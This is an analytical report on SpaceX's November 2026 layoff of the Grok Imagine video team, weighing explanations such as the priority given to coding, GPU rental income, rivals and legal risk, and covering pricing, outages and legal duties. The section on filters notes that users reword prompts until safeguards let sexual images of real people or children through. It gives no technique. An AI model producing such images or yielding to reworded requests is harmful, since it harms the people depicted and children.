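The insiders' explanation has the best support, but it doesn't fully explain why SpaceX laid off the developers. Some of the other proposed reasons may have contributed.

### Coding tools and Grok Bot

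According to Jiemian, people familiar with the matter said the company was giving priority to AI coding tools and to Grok Bot, its AI agent product. TMTPost wrote that the company was shifting its resources to those products, which is a stronger claim because a company can favour one product without taking anything from another. Both sites were paraphrasing the same report, so TMTPost's wording is weak evidence that SpaceX moved Imagine's money or chips to coding.

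The company's actions over the previous four months fit the insiders' account. In July it released Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, which it was about to buy. The companies described the model as "built for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge work", according to Martin Peers of The Information. A week earlier SpaceX had introduced a tool that lets small businesses set up an AI to answer customers' phone calls. Peers considered the company "late to the party" in both markets.

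SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 15 August. Around then, Musk addressed Cursor's staff for the first time and told them that his AI company had "fallen behind", according to a report in The Information based on five insiders and cited in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). The Information summed up his message as "he wasn't used to losing". Pearl thought the purchase was meant to help Musk catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

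So there is good evidence that coding came first, but it doesn't explain why SpaceX dismissed the Imagine developers instead of giving them other work. Many of them should have been able to move to Grok's core features, as the Digital Optimus engineers had in September. For the Imagine Model team, xAI wanted people who had worked on large distributed machine-learning systems, preferably with experience of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and agents. Those skills are also useful for coding models.

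SpaceX may have offered some of them other jobs, it may have had enough engineers after buying Cursor, or managers may have thought the team was performing badly. There isn't enough public information to tell which of these is true.

### Chips that earn more when rented

The rental contracts gave SpaceX a strong reason to use fewer chips for Imagine, and Musk had told staff to judge products by revenue per GPU. But laying off developers saves very little compared with what renting out chips earns, unless the developers were using a lot of chips themselves.

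The advertised base salary for Imagine's engineers was $180,000 to $440,000 a year. For 60 people, that totals $10.8 million to $26.4 million, with a midpoint of $18.6 million, excluding shares and benefits. Google pays SpaceX about $100,000 a year per GPU under its contract, so at the midpoint the whole group's salaries would equal the rent from about 185 GPUs. In June, SpaceX had contracts to rent out about 435,000 GPUs.

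The chips that the team used for training and experiments could be worth far more than its salaries. If the team had 5,000 of them (an invented figure), SpaceX could rent them to Google for about $500 million a year, roughly 27 times the salaries. Closing the team would free those chips, but not the ones that make clips for users, because the tool stayed open.

The rent explanation accounts for the dismissals mainly if SpaceX had decided not to pay for training another video model. Otherwise, the company could have saved many chips by limiting free use of Imagine, without dismissing anyone. OpenAI had made a similar decision about Sora, but it then closed the product as well.

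According to one account, Imagine's share of computing power had already shrunk before the layoffs. If so, the developers may have had too few chips left to train a competitive model. The layoffs would then have resulted from an earlier decision about chips and freed few additional ones.

The timing also weakens the rent explanation. Anthropic began renting in May, and SpaceX's AI group released its largest Imagine updates of the year over the next three months. Anthropic agreed to pay much more in the autumn, so rent could have been the deciding factor in November, but there is no public evidence that it was. The Chinese sites do not mention rent in their summaries of the insiders' explanation.

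### Rivals ahead

Musk admitted to Cursor's staff that his company had "fallen behind." Pearl names OpenAI and Anthropic as the rivals, but Imagine competed mainly with Google and ByteDance, so the admission may not have applied to Imagine.

The Information filed its story under ByteDance and Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's video model, as well as under Imagine and Grok Bot. Its reporters evidently saw competition as part of the story, but the filing is not evidence that Nicolls or Musk gave competition as a reason for the cuts.

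Imagine's position in November is uncertain. After five months without a successor to Video 1.5, it could easily have fallen well behind.

Even if it had fallen behind, that alone wouldn't explain a cut. SpaceX was behind in coding too, and there it spent $60 billion to catch up. The company must have thought that catching up in coding was worth more or was more likely to succeed. So this explanation depends on the insiders' one, because a weak position in video would have made it easier to choose coding.

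### Legal risk

The legal trouble over Grok's sexualised images continued after the layoffs. New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (1 December 2026).

News of that lawsuit came more than two weeks after the layoffs, so it is evidence that the risk was real, but not that the risk caused the layoffs. SpaceX may have known that the state was preparing a case, but there is no public sign that this influenced the decision.

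Laying off developers is also a poor way to reduce legal risk. The company is still answerable for pictures Grok has already made, and users could still make new ones. If any of the 60 people laid off worked on safeguards, the layoffs may even have increased the risk. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would more likely have restricted the tool, as X did in January, or closed it.

Legal risk is more plausible as a background reason for the cuts. A product that attracts regulators takes up management time and adds legal fees, so it has to bring in more revenue to be worthwhile. That could have counted against Imagine when executives compared it with coding tools. But the worst of the scandal was ten months old by November, and the company had kept investing in Imagine through the summer.

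### Was the team to be rebuilt?

QbitAI reported that SpaceX was advertising for a multimodal engineer at $160,000 to $250,000 a year when it dismissed the team. Its job listings from earlier in the year make it much less likely that the company wanted to replace the developers with new or cheaper ones.

The company had used one title, Member of Technical Staff, for several vacancies and distinguished them by team. It first published the multimodal vacancy on 17 April, almost seven months before the layoffs, according to SpaceXAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). By 7 November it had changed the title and pay but not the description of the work, as SpaceX's *Sr. Model Engineer, Multimodal Understanding* shows. Another record, also titled *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), is for a vacancy on Imagine's product team.

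| Vacancy | When it was listed in 2026 | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine Product | From 6 March, still listed in early September | $180,000 to $440,000 |
| Imagine Model | Still on an investor's job board in late October | $180,000 to $440,000 |
| Multimodal Understanding | From 17 April | $180,000 to $440,000 |
| Multimodal Understanding, senior | By 7 November | $220,000 to $357,000 |
| Multimodal engineer, as QbitAI reported | About the time of the layoffs | $160,000 to $250,000 |

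The job QbitAI described was probably one grade below the senior one. SpaceX seems to have replaced a single wide pay range with a narrower range for each level, as fast-growing companies ordinarily do. If so, the lower salary is not a sign that it wanted cheaper replacements. The saving would have been small anyway. Replacing 60 people paid at the midpoint of the old range with 60 paid at the midpoint of QbitAI's range would save $6.3 million a year in base pay, about the rent from 63 GPUs.

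The vacancy was still relevant to video, because SpaceX wanted the new engineer to work on "understanding and generation" of images, video and audio. A successful applicant might therefore have worked on a future version of Imagine. In April, SpaceXAI had listed hands-on experience with multimodal training as a basic qualification, but by November the only basic qualifications for the senior job were experience of writing production-quality code and of training large models. If SpaceX had urgently needed to replace video specialists, it would have had little reason to drop the multimodal requirement.

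The advertisements better fit a more modest reading, in which SpaceX wanted its main Grok models to handle pictures and video and was willing to hire for that work while ending the team that developed Imagine as a product. Some video generation research could then continue inside the main model group, which would be consistent with Musk's view that video is essential for AGI. But one vacancy, or even several, is not evidence that SpaceX plans to restore a team of 60.

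SpaceX may instead have decided to end the Imagine Model team quite suddenly, or the people who managed its job listings may not have known what executives were planning. The advertisement for the team was still on the job board of Duke Capital Partners, an investor, in late October, and it used the AI group's new name. The company's own job records still used the old name, SpaceXAI, in late August, so someone had updated the text during the autumn, perhaps only by changing the standard introduction on every advertisement. Investors' job boards often show vacancies that a company has stopped filling, so the advertisement is only a hint about when SpaceX made the decision.

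### What happened to the developers

Little is publicly known about where the roughly 60 developers went or what they thought of the decision. Some may have been among the unnamed people who spoke to reporters. It is also unclear how many built models and how many worked on the app, which affects how hard it would be for SpaceX to resume development.

Competitors had hired some of the people who left the AI group earlier in the year, but some of those who left had resigned, and people who resign often have another job waiting. The Imagine developers all lost their jobs at the same time, eight months after OpenAI announced it was leaving the same market.

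## Grok Imagine since the layoffs

According to 界面 (Jiemian), users could still open Grok Imagine on 13 November, the day The Information reported the layoffs. The next day, the Imagine team's account announced that people could now make images and videos in the main Grok assistant, as described in TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). The Grok account added that SpaceX's AI group was bringing more of its products together. The group announced no new model, price or usage limit, and didn't say the separate Imagine service would close.

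The move to a single app suggests that SpaceX still wanted people to use Imagine. It isn't evidence that anyone was developing Imagine's models, because engineers on the Grok app could have done most of the work without the Imagine team. One app needs fewer people than two, so the move could have been a first step in winding Imagine down, but the group was also merging other products and probably began the work before the layoffs.

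It is less clear whether free users could still use the tool. xAI had made the generator free in October 2025, then limited image generation on X to paying users in January. Neither Jiemian nor TecStudio distinguishes free users from subscribers in its November article. Developers who paid for the API still had access.

### Models and prices

On 26 November, xAI's *Pricing* listed two image models and three video models. Image 2.0 cost 4 to 8 cents a picture, depending on size and quality, and the older image model cost 2 cents. Developers paid for video by the second.

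| Video model | 480p | 720p | 1080p | One minute at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video 1.5 Lite | $0.02 | $0.03 | $0.14 | $1.80 |
| Older model | $0.05 | $0.07 | not offered | $4.20 |
| Video 1.5 | $0.08 | $0.14 | $0.25 | $8.40 |

Three of the five models were already on sale in July at the same starting prices (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). Lite's highest price, 14 cents a second for 1080p video, looks odd because Lite produces 1080p by enlarging 720p video, so developers paid 11 cents a second for the enlargement alone. 720p video from the full Video 1.5 model cost the same 14 cents.

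Lite is the only model that could be mistaken for a release made after the cuts. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* marked it "New" on 17 November, but had also done so on 13 November, so the developers must have trained it before they left or while they were leaving. The price list is dated 10 October, which would put Lite's release about a month before the layoffs, but it also includes a voice model that came out on 14 October, so xAI evidently updates the tables without changing the date.

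xAI showed no sign of rationing developers' access. On 29 November it still let a developer send Video 1.5 ten requests a second, or 36,000 an hour, and served the model from two US regions. Few customers would need that many clips, and the limit doesn't guarantee that xAI could supply them, but xAI could easily have lowered it if it were in a hurry to free chips.

xAI made only one change in November, retiring the image model from May on the 2nd, as planned, before the layoffs. The replacement, Image 2.0 at its low quality setting, costs one cent less per picture and didn't require developers to change their programs, according to xAI's *grok-imagine-image-quality Retirement on November 2, 2026*.

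As of 24 November, xAI had not announced the retirement of any video model in its release notes. It gave 60 days' notice of the image model's retirement. If it does the same for the video models, they would remain available until at least 23 January 2027, but xAI may not follow that precedent.

Meanwhile, Releasebot's *xAI Release Notes* (2026), a feed that collects companies' software updates, recorded 12 versions of SpaceX's coding tool, Grok Build, between 16 November and 2 December and nothing for Imagine. On 30 November, SpaceX combined Grok Build with software from Cursor and let customers use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in it. Counting entries exaggerates the contrast, because xAI documents even small fixes to Grok Build and has often left Imagine releases out of its notes, but the contrast still fits the insiders' account that coding came first.

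### An ageing place on the leaderboards

In the retirement notice of early September, xAI wrote that Image 2.0 at low quality ranked second on Arena for editing images and third for making them from text. This is the latest dated ranking in xAI's documents. Imagine's first-place video ranking from June is too old to show how it compared with its rivals in December.

If nobody updates a model, its ranking falls as rivals improve, even though its output stays the same. Microsoft's August image model scored 79 points higher than its predecessor. If a rival level with Imagine improved by that much, viewers comparing the two would choose Imagine's picture about 39% of the time, or about 29% after a second improvement of the same size. Imagine's subscribers might notice no change in their results, but people choosing a new tool would have a growing reason to pick a rival.

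### The fault of 4 December

Image generation began failing for some users of Grok Bot, SpaceX's AI agent, at 06:21 UTC on 4 December. Three minutes later, xAI posted that it had identified the cause and was rolling out a fix, according to outages.live's *Degraded image generation in Grok Bot* (2026). xAI said Grok Bot's other features still worked.

The fault shows that people were still using the image generator three weeks after the layoffs and that someone was repairing it. xAI's name for the affected part, "Grok Bot: Imagine", also shows that Grok Bot depends on Imagine, so SpaceX has a reason to keep the image models running even if it loses interest in Imagine as a separate product. That reason is weaker for video, because xAI's post mentioned only images. Grok Bot's engineers may have made the repair, rather than the few people left on Imagine.

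Faults are common across xAI's products, so this one is not evidence of decline. In 90 days, outages.live counted 66 incidents on 47 different days. Half of them lasted less than about an hour.

Even a service in good condition would probably have had a failure in this period. Suppose Imagine's part of Grok Bot fails once every 30 days on average (an invented figure) and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in the 23 days from 13 November to 6 December is then 1 − e^(−23/30), or about 54%. Showing a decline would require comparing how often Imagine failed, and how long repairs took, before and after the layoffs.

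### What a few people can do

A few people can keep a finished video model running without its developers because the servers apply the same weights, the numbers set during training, to every request. The remaining staff have to watch for failures, restart machines, undo faulty updates and add servers when demand rises.

Even this is a lot of work for a handful of people. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. If only three or four remain, they must take turns being on call or rely on the engineers who run servers for the rest of Grok. They probably rely on those engineers, because one company would have little reason to run separate data-centre operations for its video tool.

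A small team could also make modest improvements. It could correct a common fault by training the existing model a little further on well-chosen examples, or adjust settings to generate clips faster and more cheaply. A better image model from another part of the group could improve the opening frames of clips made from text, without any work on the video model.

Training a successor is a much larger job. A team has to gather an enormous amount of video, remove poor and illegal material, and label the rest accurately. It then trains candidate designs at a small scale, picks one and trains it on thousands of chips, dealing with inevitable hardware failures. Then it uses people's preferences to improve the results, matches the sound to the picture, tests for dangerous output and makes the model fast enough to sell. Different specialists usually do these jobs, and much of what they know about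 why earlier attempts failed is never written down.

Coding agents weaken this argument somewhat. Grok Build can run several agents at once, which could let a few engineers write and test far more software than they could have a year or two earlier. But a successor to Imagine would also need chips, and renting those out could bring in far more than the developers' salaries cost. Whether Imagine gets a successor therefore depends more on Musk's willingness to give up that rental income than on how many people stayed.

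### The filters

Unlike the rest of the product, safeguards get worse if nobody maintains them, because people who want sexual images of a neighbour or a child keep trying new wordings until one gets through. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* cites Reuters reporting that the abuse continued after last winter's scandal, even after xAI had promised to deal with it.

At the rate xAI announced in February, about 41 million videos a day, even a filter that let through only one unlawful clip per million videos would let through about 41 a day.

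It isn't clear who maintains these filters now. Jiemian wrote only that a few employees stayed to keep the product running. They may also handle safety, or another team may. The layoffs would matter much less for the filters if a central safety team had always maintained them for all of Grok.

xAI's developer documents suggest that at least some of the protection is shared. xAI wrote that its system judges whether a request breaks the usage rules, and that the customer still pays for generation if it does. For requests that the system stops before generation in one part of the API, xAI charges a 5-cent fee, slightly more than the price of the cheapest Image 2.0 picture. In September xAI also gave developers a way to label each of their own users, so that it could trace a violation to a person instead of blaming the developer's whole account. xAI listed this for text requests and batch jobs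 but did not mention ordinary image and video requests.

These measures apply to developers, but most of Imagine's output seems to have come from ordinary users. When AI Forensics tested X's new rules in January, the rules worked fairly well on X but not on Grok's own website and app. The November change put image and video creation inside the main Grok assistant, so the filters there now matter more. xAI may well have strengthened them since January, but confirming that would require a new test.

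### Legal duties and open cases

The company's legal duties don't depend on how many people work on Imagine. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule clearly covers X, but it is harder to apply to a clip that stays in a private Grok account, because the rule is about published material.

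US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest platforms, including X. They must assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal content, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

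Much of this work falls to X's moderators, who handle complaints and remove posts, so dismissing Imagine's developers may not have slowed it. Losing them would matter more if a regulator required changes to the model itself. A few people could quickly block certain requests, but retraining the model so that it couldn't produce the images at all would be much harder for them.

The newest case is New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, which MadRobot reported on 1 December. As of the first week of December, a court had hardly had time to test the state's claims. The state alleges that managers ignored warnings from staff. If it can show this, cutting the team afterwards would be no defence for what happened earlier.

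Among the older cases, the inquiries in Canada and California were still open in April. That information is too old to show the December status of those inquiries or of the European and French investigations of X.

### Musk's comments

Musk's reported remarks in late November were about demand for SpaceX's computing power, and Imagine's users can't tell from them whether SpaceX will pay for a new video model. The Imagine and Grok accounts made the 14 November announcement, and TecStudio's article does not quote Musk.

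Musk appears not to have publicly explained the layoffs by early December. He posts so often that he may have praised or shared an Imagine clip since then, as he did many times in March, but that would reveal little about his plans. A commitment of staff or chips, or a date for the next model, would be much more informative.
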